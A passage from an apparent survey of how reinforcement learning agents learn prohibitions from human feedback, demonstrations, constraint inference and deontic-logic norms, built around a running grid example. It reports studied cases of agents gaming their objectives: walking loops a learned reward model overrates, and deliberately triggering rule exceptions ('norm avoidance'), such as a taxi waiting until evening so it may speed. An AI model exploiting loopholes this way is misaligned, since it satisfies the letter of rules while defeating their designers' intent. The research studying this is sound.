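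These habits could affect how well the colour-based agent learns from people. Hsiung and colleagues expect human teachers to do as well as their random mix or better, because people choose their method for a reason. But if people respond to a step into X with "up", the agent gets the weaker of the two updates in the example above. If people instead see the step as a failure to understand the rule, they may say "bad", which teaches the prohibition faster.

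The teacher's choice of method could itself give the agent information. A teacher who switches from giving instructions to saying "bad" may be signalling that the agent broke a rule rather than made a wrong movement. To use this information, the agent would need a model of how people choose between methods, which the two objectives above don't include.

### Different teachers, different scores

People can also mean different things by their evaluations. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to pick the only three cards on the board that fitted together under the rules. Some people gave partial credit for each correct card, some for each rule that the chosen cards satisfied, and most for both.

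Georgiou and colleagues then fitted a simple formula to each person's scores and used it to train a neural network on a smaller version of the game. All the strategies were consistent and seemed reasonable, but the networks' final accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 100 per cent. Teachers who knew more about machine learning did not train significantly better networks.

Partial credit could cause similar trouble on a grid with prohibited rooms. One teacher might give −2 for a step into a prohibited room, X, while another gives +1 because the agent is now closer to the goal, G. The agent then learns from the second teacher that the room is acceptable.

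### Why teach interactively at all?

People asked to list every prohibition in advance would probably forget some. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant, and gave them up to a minute per picture to list either what one is supposed to do there (prescriptions) or what one is not allowed to do (prohibitions). People listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per place, and agreed less about the prohibitions. In a second study, 100 people took longer to recognise prohibitions than prescriptions. Interactive teaching lets people add a missing rule when they see the agent break it.

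Teaching a robot also affects how much people trust it. In Chi and Malle's *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (2024), people either taught a virtual healthcare robot or only supervised it over 15 trials. The robot made many mistakes at first but hardly any by the end. The teachers lost less trust than the supervisors during the early mistakes, and their trust in the robot's ability to do other tasks increased. They also took more credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

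This could keep people teaching long enough for the agent to learn a prohibition. But the experimenters controlled the robot's behaviour, so neither the trust nor the credit is evidence that the teaching worked. A teacher who trusts the agent too early may stop checking whether it stays out of prohibited rooms.

### Combining more kinds of feedback

Later work by Metz and colleagues combined six kinds of feedback by training a separate reward model for each and averaging the predictions. The combination did as well as the best single kind in one simulated running task, but in a walking task it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Averaging can fail because it may give a poor model's prediction as much weight as a useful one's.

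In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) instead learn one reward function from all the feedback together. For each kind of feedback, they specify how likely a teacher would be to give it if a particular reward function were correct. The algorithm then looks for reward functions that make all the feedback likely, so nobody has to decide how many comparisons should count as much as one demonstration.

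The model for stops shows how this works. A stop means that the teacher ends the episode because the agent is doing badly. For a single move, the probability of a stop is

```
P(stop)  =  1 − e^(−λ · Δ)
```

Here Δ is how much worse the move was than the best available one, and λ is how strict the teacher is. In the full model, earlier mistakes also count, but older ones count less. Suppose a teacher on the example grid counts a violation as a loss of 10 points, and λ is 0.5. At (2,1), moving into X is 6 points worse than taking the detour, so the teacher stops the agent with 95 per cent probability. Bumping into the edge of the board is 1 point worse than the best move, so the probability is 39 per cent. The agent can therefore infer from a stop that it has probably made a serious mistake.

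Baur and colleagues tested this on several grids and found that each kind of feedback has its own gaps:

- Demonstrations give reliable information along the demonstrated route, but little about the rest of the board.
- Comparisons cover more of the board, but can overrate cells that the agent merely passes through often.
- Ratings identify the goal, but say little about the cells around it.
- Stops clearly mark the areas to avoid, but give little guidance about where to go instead.

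Stops have the strengths needed to teach a prohibition, but an agent that learned only from stops might never reach its goal. The algorithm recovered the true reward well when it combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. On two of the grids, it kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when either the comparisons, the ratings or the stops were unreliable, but only 38 to 50 per cent when the demonstrations were unreliable.

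However, when Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback constant, a single informative kind often beat a mix of several on the grids. All the feedback in these experiments came from programs, and real teachers may be biased or inconsistent in ways that the formulas don't capture.

### After the teacher has gone

A taught prohibition is of limited use if the agent obeys it only during teaching. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) tested whether taught behaviour persists after teaching ends, though they taught a goal instead of a prohibition. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. It received a reward of 0.4 from a programmed caregiver for reaching a green square and lost 0.045 for each step forward. After 6,000 episodes, the researchers removed the caregiver, and the agent kept learning without that reward.

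After the caregiver left, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent soon stopped going to the green square, because moving now brought only penalties. A second agent had trained a neural network to predict the caregiver's rewards. It used these predictions as its reward and continued to reach the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The agent's predictions also helped it adapt. After training on grids with one obstacle, it continued to learn on grids with five using only these predictions, and did nearly as well as an agent that still received the caregiver's rewards.

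The method depended on the caregiver giving enough feedback before leaving. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted rewards went up, but the agent reached the green square less often. It had learned to walk in loops that the network wrongly rated as rewarding. The garden-path dogs similarly exploited loops in their teachers' feedback, but here the error was in the agent's model of the teacher.

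A prohibition can disappear in a similar way if the agent avoids X only because of the teacher's penalty. Once the teacher leaves, an agent that keeps learning and sometimes explores will find that the direct route is better again and start crossing X. An agent that never tries X may keep avoiding it because it has no way to learn that the penalty is gone.

The colour-based agent doesn't have this problem, because its weights change only when it receives feedback. If the teacher leaves when X has a weight of −7, the weight stays at −7. The agent will keep avoiding X on the original board, but if it moves to the larger board, it will take the shortcut with no teacher there to correct it.

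## Inferring prohibited cells from others' behaviour

An agent can also learn a prohibition by watching others obey it. If it sees someone take the 8-move detour on the example grid and knows they wanted to arrive quickly, it can infer that something on the direct route was probably prohibited.

Inferring a prohibited cell from a detour depends on knowing the goal, because someone who likes the top row would take the same detour without any prohibition. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods in this field therefore usually assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour.

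### How much one detour reveals

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a model of the task that has a reward but no prohibitions. They assume that the demonstrator is good at the task but not perfect, so that a route with total reward R has the probability

```
P(route)  =  e^R / Z
```

where Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. Forbidding a cell removes the routes through it from this sum, which makes every remaining route more likely. The best explanation is the prohibition that removes the most probability without ruling out anything a demonstrator did.

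The example grid has 25 routes from A to G that never visit a cell twice: 9 through X and 16 along the top. If the demonstrator chooses among these, and each move gives −1, the probabilities are:

| | Nothing forbidden | X forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| The direct route | 66% | 0 |
| All other routes through X | 22% | 0 |
| All routes along the top | 12% | 100% |
| Any one of the 8-move detours | 1.2% | 10.2% |

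A single 8-move detour is therefore 8.4 times as likely if X is forbidden as if no cell is, and two such detours are 70 times as likely.

### Choosing which cells to forbid

If the algorithm could forbid any combination of cells and actions, the best fit would always be to forbid everything that no demonstrator did. One remedy is to penalise the size of the set, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm instead adds one prohibition at a time:

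1. For each cell, action and other feature, calculate the proportion of expected routes that include it.
2. Discard those that occur in any demonstration.
3. Forbid the one with the highest proportion.
4. Recalculate the expected routes and repeat, until another prohibition would hardly improve the fit.

This greedy method may miss the best combination of prohibitions. With two prohibitions, it still excludes at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best pair would exclude, and with any number it excludes at least 63 per cent of what the best set of that size would.

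On the example grid, the inference depends on which detour the demonstrator takes. If it is the inner detour, through (2,1) and (4,1), X is the obvious candidate because it lies on 88 per cent of the expected routes, and no other unvisited cell lies on more than 20 per cent.

If the demonstrator keeps to the outer edge, the algorithm forbids the wrong cell. The demonstrator then avoids (2,1) and (4,1) as well as X, and each of these two cells lies on 92 per cent of the expected routes because every route through X passes both. The algorithm forbids one of the two, and it does not go on to forbid X because no remaining route leads through it.

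The inner detour causes a different problem in the second round. Once X is forbidden, 68 per cent of the expected routes pass through (1,2). This demonstrator also avoided that cell, so the algorithm may forbid it too. One demonstration of each detour solves both problems, because X is then the only cell that nobody entered.

### Tests on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid with diagonal moves, where the demonstrator had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The prohibitions covered certain cells, an action and a coloured feature of the board. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm selected only real prohibitions but missed some, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which a demonstrator heading for that goal would rarely do even without the ban.

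The false positive rate, the share of selected prohibitions that were not real, fell as the number of demonstrations grew and rose when the algorithm kept selecting prohibitions for smaller improvements in fit. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the model's predictions closely matched the demonstrations, but many of its prohibitions were false.

In a second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had first learned a reward from people walking through the empty room. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the cells that the obstacle covered and also marked three free cells.

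This method can infer a prohibition only if every demonstrator respects it. If even one demonstrator in a hundred walks through cell X, the algorithm cannot select X as prohibited.

### Probabilities and preferences

A Bayesian method assigns a probability to each possible prohibition instead of choosing a single set. Suppose the agent starts out 10 per cent sure that X is forbidden and 90 per cent sure that nothing is. With the probabilities above, one 8-move detour raises the probability that X is forbidden to 48 per cent, a second to 89 per cent and a third to over 98 per cent. The agent can then avoid cells that are probably forbidden, or ask about them.

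People can also compare routes instead of walking them. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) infers constraints from people's preferences between demonstrations. One comparison can provide more evidence than one demonstration. In a common model of preferences, the odds that someone prefers one route to another are e raised to the difference in their scores. If nothing were forbidden, a person would prefer the 8-move detour to the direct route less than 2 per cent of the time. That preference is therefore about 55 times as likely if X is forbidden, while a single observed detour is 8.4 times as likely.

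### A prohibition shared by people with different goals

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows what people want. It uses comparisons from many people who have different goals but all avoid the same unsafe states. The agent has to learn the shared prohibition and apply it to a new task.

The obvious approach is to learn one reward from everyone's comparisons and add it to the reward for the new task, but the learned reward also includes people's own goals. If most of them were heading for the top-right corner of the board, an agent meant to go to G would be drawn to that corner too. Lin and Brown prove that the learned reward ranks every safe route above every unsafe one, given unlimited data and a large enough shared penalty. For routes of 12 moves and individual rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty would have to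 exceed 24.

Their alternative has three steps:

1. Group the comparisons by the goals that seem to lie behind them.
2. Learn a separate skill, a policy that serves the goal and respects the prohibition, for each group.
3. Train the agent on the new task's reward, but let it act only by choosing among these skills.

They tested this in six simulated control environments. Below, a task reward of 1 is the result of a method that had access to the true safety reward, and a violation score of 1 is the result of training on the task reward alone:

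| Method | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and learned reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Choosing among skills (two versions) | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Access to the true safety reward | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The advantage grew when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others. Some results were weaker than the averages. In one navigation task, a version of the skill method still had a sixth as many violations as the agent that ignored safety. A program made all the comparisons, and when Lin and Brown reversed some of them at random, violations increased while task performance hardly changed.

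### Is a separate constraint necessary?

Most methods that infer constraints solve three nested problems. They look for a cost function that explains the demonstrations, the weight λ that enforces it, and the best policy given both. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the weight is redundant. A cost of 1 for entering X with λ at 5 has the same effect as a cost of 5 with no λ. An algorithm that can learn costs of any size can therefore treat the constraint as an extra negative reward and use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

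Tests on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the track, compared the two approaches. The basic version of the proposed method had fewer violations than the standard three-level method on nearly every measure. With some refinements, it also earned significantly more reward before the first violation. For one robot, both methods kept violations near zero even when up to 80 per cent of the demonstrations broke the rule.

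Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has limits. Results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different underlying learning algorithms, so the comparison does not show that the simpler approach is always better.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already proved, in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, that an extra reward shared by all demonstrators sometimes cannot explain their behaviour. In the example grid, suppose two demonstrators may each cross X in one episode out of ten, and both use the full allowance. One loses 1 point per move and the other loses 2. By the earlier calculations, the first demonstrator's behaviour is optimal only if the penalty for X is exactly 4, and the second's only if it is exactly 8. No single penalty therefore explains both, even though they obey the same limit.

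If X is completely forbidden, the conflict disappears, because any penalty above 8 keeps both demonstrators out. Lindner and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for limits that allow some violations.

CoCoRL does not need to know the demonstrators' rewards. A mixture of safe policies is also safe on average, so CoCoRL lets the agent use any policy whose expected behaviour matches such a mixture. The tests used ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. CoCoRL stayed within the limits, even when the agent moved from a slippery grid to one without slipping. All three methods that learned an extra reward exceeded them, including one that knew the demonstrators' true rewards.

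Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) responded directly to Hugessen and colleagues in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that learning an extra reward does take less data. Their bound on the data needed to learn a separate cost is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. But they also proved that the extra reward can fail in a new environment, where different rewards or movements may outweigh it. A separate cost keeps the agent safe in the situations that the two environments share.

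The longer detour causes the same problem here. An extra reward of −5 for entering X is enough to keep the agent out on the original board, but not on the one with the 12-move detour. Hugessen and colleagues propose that the designer learn the cost as an extra reward, but then use it as a constraint and find a new λ for each task. With a limit of zero, λ would rise above 1.6 on the larger board, and the agent would stay out of X. So the simpler method may be good enough for learning a prohibition, as long as the designer doesn't transfer the result as a fixed penalty. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise argues that explicit safety constraints are essential for transferring learned rewards efficiently.

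### Forbidden cells and cells that lead to them

Even a separate constraint may not transfer to an agent that moves differently. If the patch of ice described earlier is at (2,1), competent demonstrators will avoid it as carefully as X, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour which of the two cells is forbidden.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. Under idealised conditions, constraint inference recovers all the states from which a violation is inevitable, and these depend on how the demonstrator moves. This is useful for an agent that moves in the same way, because a shield would keep it out of the same states. However, a robot with spiked wheels would learn to avoid ice that it could cross safely. A robot that slips more easily than the demonstrator would learn to avoid too few states, and could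 enter cells from which it can't avoid X.

### Obligations and permissions from demonstrations

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, skip the inference about rewards. ("Deontic" refers to what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.) Their agent watches others perform a task and applies three rules in each state:

- If everyone took the same action, it is obligatory.
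- If people took different actions, all of those actions are permitted.
- Any action that nobody took is forbidden.

The agent then learns the task by reinforcement learning, using only the actions that remain. Suppose it has seen the inner and the outer detour on the example grid. It can choose between up and right at A, and between right and down at (4,3). In the other ten cells, it has to do what the demonstrators did. It can't enter X, even in its first episode, and every route open to it takes 8 moves.

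The experiment used a simulated supermarket of 19 by 23 cells, where the agent had to fetch a shopping basket without breaking norms such as not bumping into shelves or other shoppers. After 1,000 demonstrations, 278 of the 349 cells where the agent had to decide had a single obligatory action. The restricted agent completed the task nearly every time from the start. An ordinary Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to do well, even though it received a penalty for each violation. Inverse reinforcement learning took about 50 hours to recover a reward for the same task.

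The speed comparison leaves out the training needed to produce the demonstrations. They came from a Q-learning agent that had trained for 2,500 episodes and violated norms along the way. Scheutz and Little also did not compare their method with copying the demonstrators, which would be a natural test because the agent has no choice in four cells out of five.

An extension of the method inferred more general obligations by finding places that several demonstrators visited and checking what had changed between those places. From two shopping trips with different lists, the agent concluded that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Unlike the rules for single cells, these obligations could carry over to another shop.

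The method assumes that actions always have the expected result. If the agent slips into a cell that no demonstrator visited, all its actions there count as forbidden and it has no guidance on how to get out. The agent can also break rules that depend on previous steps, such as the earlier limit of two steps in a row on a bomb. If one demonstrator pauses on a bomb for a step and another walks straight off, the agent will treat both actions as permitted, so it may pause for too long.

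### Learning norms from a whole community

In a community, the agent can combine evidence from many people with different aims. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), each agent assumes that everyone follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. It assigns a probability to each norm in a list of candidates. Whenever someone acts, the agent calculates how likely that action would be with and without each norm, and updates the probabilities.

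Suppose the learner on the example grid sees another agent at (2,1), and a violation would count as a loss of 10 points. If agents choose actions in proportion to e raised to their Q-values, the two hypotheses predict the following:

| Observed move | Probability if X is permitted | Probability if X is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 8% | 66% |
| Right, into X | 61% | 0.2% |

Each agent that goes up multiplies the odds of a prohibition by 8. Starting from a probability of 5 per cent, three such observations raise it above 95 per cent. One agent that enters X divides the odds by about 370, but roughly three more that go up cancel this out. Unlike Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, this learner can therefore recover from seeing a violation.

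Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated world with apple orchards, private territories and a river that gradually becomes polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from other agents' land and a duty for cleaners to clean the river. A fourth agent watched them and considered 68 possible norms. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from punishment needed millions.

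Prohibitions also survived better than obligations as new agents replaced old ones. A ban on eating too many apples passed to the next generation even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Even with lifespans of 600 steps, obligations did not survive reliably, partly because each applied only to agents in a certain role and newcomers rarely saw anyone fulfil it.

However, the learner accepted too many norms. By the end, it had found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of those it accepted were real. This was partly because it evaluated each candidate norm separately. Evidence for a norm about a river that is 30 per cent polluted also supported a norm about one that is 40 per cent polluted, and the learner could accept both.

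Another approach represents a norm as a shared preference. In *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016), pairs of people had to pass each other on a five-by-three grid and reach their goals at the same moment. They usually settled on who would use which row, and changed rows in only 14 per cent of rounds. A model that inferred a shared preference for certain rows matched this behaviour much better than one in which each player just responded to the other's last moves. But a large enough gain can outweigh such a preference, so this approach suits conventions better than strict prohibitions.

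### Cells that nobody needed to enter

Many of the false norms inferred in Oldenburg and Tan's experiment prohibited things that just happened not to occur. The experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never became very dirty. The learner inferred that agents were forbidden to move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. Oldenburg and Tan call such norms "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

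The same can happen with cells. Suppose the example board has a storeroom above (1,3), with no other exit. Nobody walking to G has any reason to go in, so they will all stay out whether or not it is forbidden. The methods described above treat this lack of evidence differently:

| Method | Unvisited cell on a short cut | Unvisited storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | forbidden | permitted |
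| Scheutz and Little | forbidden | forbidden |
| Bayesian inference with an accurate model | probability rises | probability stays the same |

If entering the storeroom would be a serious violation, forbidding entry by default is safer, but the agent can then never fetch anything from there, even if everyone is allowed to. Permitting entry by default causes no trouble while the agent is going to G, but a later task might give it a reason to go in.

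When agents learn norms from each other, a prohibition they infer by mistake can become a real one. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulations, three agents started with no norms. Each tried out norms that it thought might exist, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that those norms existed. The agents came to agree on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

More demonstrations of the same task don't help the agent learn whether the storeroom is prohibited, because people walking to G would pass it by anyway. The agent needs to see people with different goals. Someone who goes in to fetch a broom shows that entry is permitted, while someone who needs a broom but walks to a more distant cupboard suggests that it isn't. Similarly, CoCoRL is guaranteed to eventually find the best safe policy only if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the tasks the agent will face.

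## Prohibitions written as rules, in logic or in words

An agent that only watches others can't be sure why they stayed out of a cell. Someone who knows the rule can remove the doubt by stating it, and a stated rule can express much more than a list of forbidden cells. On the example grid, that list has one entry, X. None of these rules fits on it:

- Condition: the agent must not enter X at night.
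- Exception: the agent must not enter X unless it is carrying a parcel. It can pick one up at (1,2).
- Obligation: the agent must visit (1,3) before it reaches G. It breaks this rule by leaving something out, so no cell is forbidden in itself.
- Conflict: the agent must stay out of X, but when the fire alarm rings it must reach G within 5 moves. If the alarm rings while it is at A, it has to break one of the two rules.
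- Repair: the agent must not enter X, but if it does, it must report this at (5,3). Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after the agent has failed in another duty.

Deontic logic has operators for obligatory (O), permitted (P) and forbidden (F). Each can define the others. An act is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Conditions follow a vertical bar, so the rule about the night is

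```
F(enter X | night)
```

In ordinary logic, "never enter X" contradicts "a parcel carrier may enter X". Defeasible logics, which allow for exceptions, let the permission override the ban. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls a norm "defeated" when an exception to it applies. An agent that carries a parcel into X therefore does not violate the ban.

Learning such rules requires a state that includes more than the agent's cell. With the parcel rule, each of the 14 cells becomes two states, one with a parcel and one without, for a total of 28.

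### A reasoner that judges each move

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a logic program to judge the agent's moves during training. The method works as follows:

1. Translate the current state and the norms into logical formulas.
2. Use a theorem prover to check whether the agent's move is provably forbidden.
3. If it is, give the agent a penalty, separately from the task reward.
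4. Learn two Q-values for each action, one for the reward and one for the penalties.
5. In each state, keep the actions with the fewest expected violations, and choose the one with the highest expected reward among them.

Neufeld tested this on a five-by-three version of Pac-Man with one randomly moving ghost and 11 food pellets. Winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and each step subtracted 1. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man could eat the ghost for another 200 points. The only duty was to be benevolent. Under two further rules, eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person.

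The agents trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games. In some tests, the reasoner also filtered out forbidden moves.

| Training | Filter in the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Reward and penalties | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Reward and penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

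The agent trained with penalties still ate a ghost about once every seven games. The filter stopped this almost completely, but it ruined the play of the agent trained on reward alone.

In the example grid, an agent trained without the prohibition has learned that at (2,1) moving right is worth −3, moving down into the edge −4 and moving up −5. If a filter then blocks "right", the agent will move down instead and bump into the edge forever. An agent trained with penalties has already learned to go around X, so the filter only has to block its remaining errors.

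Neufeld also proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies have the fewest violations. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's total, so their order stays the same. A designer who ranks violations ahead of reward can therefore use a penalty of any size. Neufeld tried a weighted sum of the two values as well, with identical results in the game. The size of the penalty does matter for the weighted sum, because the weight times the penalty has to exceed a threshold (4 on the example grid).

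Under this method, when two norms conflict, an agent that follows the higher-priority norm gets no penalty for breaking the other, even if the agent caused the conflict. Contrary-to-duty obligations, which say what the agent must do if it breaks another obligation, have no effect. For example, suppose the agent must go up at (2,1) or, failing that, must at least go left. Going left gets the same penalty as going right into X.

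Alcaraz extended this kind of agent so that several parties can argue about whether a norm applies. In one example, the norm is that a self-driving taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, but the police reply that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the exception and restores the ban. On a ten-by-ten taxi grid, the agent learned to avoid violations and earned 77 points out of a possible 79 without violations.

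An agent that ranks avoiding violations first cannot accept even a small added risk of violation for any gain, however large. Alcaraz therefore also tested a tolerance, which keeps all actions whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest available. With a margin of one violation, the taxi cut across a piece of pavement to save time. The margin applies to each move separately, so it does not cap the total for an episode as a cost limit does.

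### Restraining bolts

A theorem prover that runs at every new state slows training, and Neufeld's version does not cover deadlines. A restraining bolt avoids both problems. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and named it after the devices that make droids obey in *Star Wars*. Like a shield, it uses an automaton to track a temporal-logic rule, but it changes the agent's reward without interfering with the agent's moves. The automaton's state becomes part of the agent's state, so the agent can learn rules that depend on what it did earlier.

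The original bolt pays the agent while it satisfies the rule. This causes trouble with conditional rules, because an agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, do not take wood" wherever there is no tree. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, worked through an example with a travelling merchant. The merchant gets 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item it delivers to the market, and the bolt pays it r points per step for leaving the trees alone. With a discount factor of 0.9:

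- r must be above 103, or the merchant will take the wood anyway.
- r must be below 60, or the merchant will stay among bandits, making 15 hopeless attempts to escape, because each one earns another payment.

No value of r meets both conditions.

On the example grid, suppose a bolt gives a reward of r for every move that does not enter X. The direct route then scores −4 + 3r and the detour −8 + 8r, so the agent prefers the detour if r is above 0.8. But if r is above 1, every permitted move increases the total score and the agent has no reason to finish. The designer therefore has to choose a value between 0.8 and 1. On the board with the 12-move detour, the lower limit rises to 0.89.

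Neufeld and colleagues solved this by charging for violations instead of paying for compliance. They trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms:

| Norms | Charges | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up the cargo | 5 for entering, 120 for keeping the cargo | gave up its cargo in an area it could not avoid, and went around the next one |
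| Take no wood, unless carrying none | 100 for taking wood, cancelled by a payment of 100 if it had none | took wood once |
| Reach the market before sunset | 50 for being late | took a shorter, less profitable route |

The automaton has to reset after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would also have entered the second dangerous area, because its first violation would have counted against it whether or not it avoided the second.

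These results show that charges can express repairs, exceptions and deadlines. They include only one route for each set of norms, so they don't show how reliably the merchant complies. Neufeld and colleagues found the charges by trial and error, and a charge, like any fixed penalty, can be too small. The charge of 5 for entering a dangerous area probably worked only because the merchant would also have lost its cargo there.

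### Rewarding each fulfilled norm

Rewarding compliance works better with obligations that the agent can fulfil only once. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, trained a robot to shop in a simulated store. The set of norms for this social situation, which they call an institution, required the robot to pick up batteries, pay at the cash register and leave by the door, in that order. At any moment, each norm is fulfilled, violated or neutral.

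At first, the robot received a reward only when it fulfilled every norm. This worked in a store with three items. With 13 items, only one run in ten succeeded, even though the robot did not yet have to leave by the door.

Tomic and colleagues then added a reward for each norm as the robot fulfilled it. With five norms, each was worth 0.2, and fulfilling all of them earned 1 more. Such rewards can keep a learner from finding the best behavior, because it already earns most of the reward without it. For example, a robot that pays before it picks up the batteries violates one norm but could still collect 0.8 from the others. To prevent this, the researchers either stopped all rewards after a violation or restarted the episode, which worked slightly better. The robot now improved steadily, though 4 million steps were still too few for some runs.

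The best results came from also simplifying what the robot perceived. The robot received details only of the objects that the norms mentioned, which reduced its input from 162 numbers to 39. It could then buy a drill instead of batteries without retraining.

If the robot restarts after a violation, it never experiences what comes next, so it cannot learn a contrary-to-duty obligation such as returning to the store to pay. The store example did not show this drawback.

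### Norm avoidance

A rule with an exception gives the agent a reason to bring the exception about. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and noticed it on the taxi grid. Speeding halved the time penalty for each move. It was forbidden, but a taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late and was allowed to speed. In a version with no time penalty until the taxi had a passenger, the agent waited for the evening and earned the highest possible reward without violating the rule.

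People do this too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose, partly because dog owners were allowed to go out.

The parcel rule creates the same opportunity on the example grid. An agent that has no use for a parcel can fetch one from (1,2), walk through X and reach G in 6 moves:

| Route | Violations | Entries into X under an exception the agent created | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | −4 |
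| Fetch a parcel, then go through X | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | −8 |

An agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward will fetch the parcel. If it considers the middle column before the reward, it will take the detour.

Alcaraz built this into the agent with separate value functions, which it learns from separate signals:

- Violations: doing what a norm forbids when no exception applies.
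- Non-compliance: doing what a norm forbids, with or without an exception.
- Defeat: whether an exception applies.
- Self-made excuses: non-compliance under an exception that the agent brought about.
- Goals: how many of its goals the agent will reach.
- Reward: the ordinary task reward.

The agent is responsible for an exception if it could have chosen an action that made the exception less likely. The values for norms record whether something happens along the route instead of adding it up at every step. Otherwise, a longer route would look worse just because the exception lasted longer.

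The three proposed methods differ in which values they use and in what order:

```
Lex     violations > self-made excuses > reward
Lex-C   violations > self-made excuses > goals > non-compliance > reward
Lex-O   as Lex-C, but forgives some self-made excuses
```

Lex-O forgives an excuse if the agent created it while pursuing another goal by a route that complied with the norms. Alcaraz compared the methods with an agent that only maximised reward, in six small decision problems without chance events:

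| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's only road | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer way round | take the longer way | no | no | yes | yes |
| An energy manager can use less power than it needs in order to be allowed to buy more | don't buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
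| The energy manager can use less in order to share with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram can wait at a stop until it is late enough to speed | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A tram can wait at a busy stop to serve more passengers | wait, but keep to the speed limit | no | yes | yes | yes |

On this account, an agent can legitimately use an exception in two situations. In the first, something outside the agent's control triggers the exception and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal, as with the car on the blocked road. In the second, the agent triggers the exception itself to pursue a separate goal that it could not reach otherwise, as when the energy manager shares power. Alcaraz's formal definition, as written, requires both conditions at once, which would make the energy manager's use of the exception illegitimate, but in the six cases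 either one is enough.

This standard makes every exception a last resort, so an agent carrying a parcel on the example grid should still take the detour. That is right if the exception exists for emergencies, but if the owner of X wants deliveries to arrive quickly, the agent has misunderstood the rule. Alcaraz acknowledges that telling a duty that still has some force from a true exception probably requires more knowledge than these methods have.

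The definition also doesn't cover an agent that keeps a rule from applying in the first place. If X is closed at night, an agent can hurry through before dark. This is usually harmless, but it could be a loophole if the agent had agreed to arrive later. Two agents could also trigger exceptions for each other, and neither would count as responsible for the exception it uses.

Lex needs the least information because, unlike the other two methods, it does not require the designer to mark which states are goals. All three methods have not yet been tested on larger problems where actions have uncertain results.

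### Rules in ordinary language

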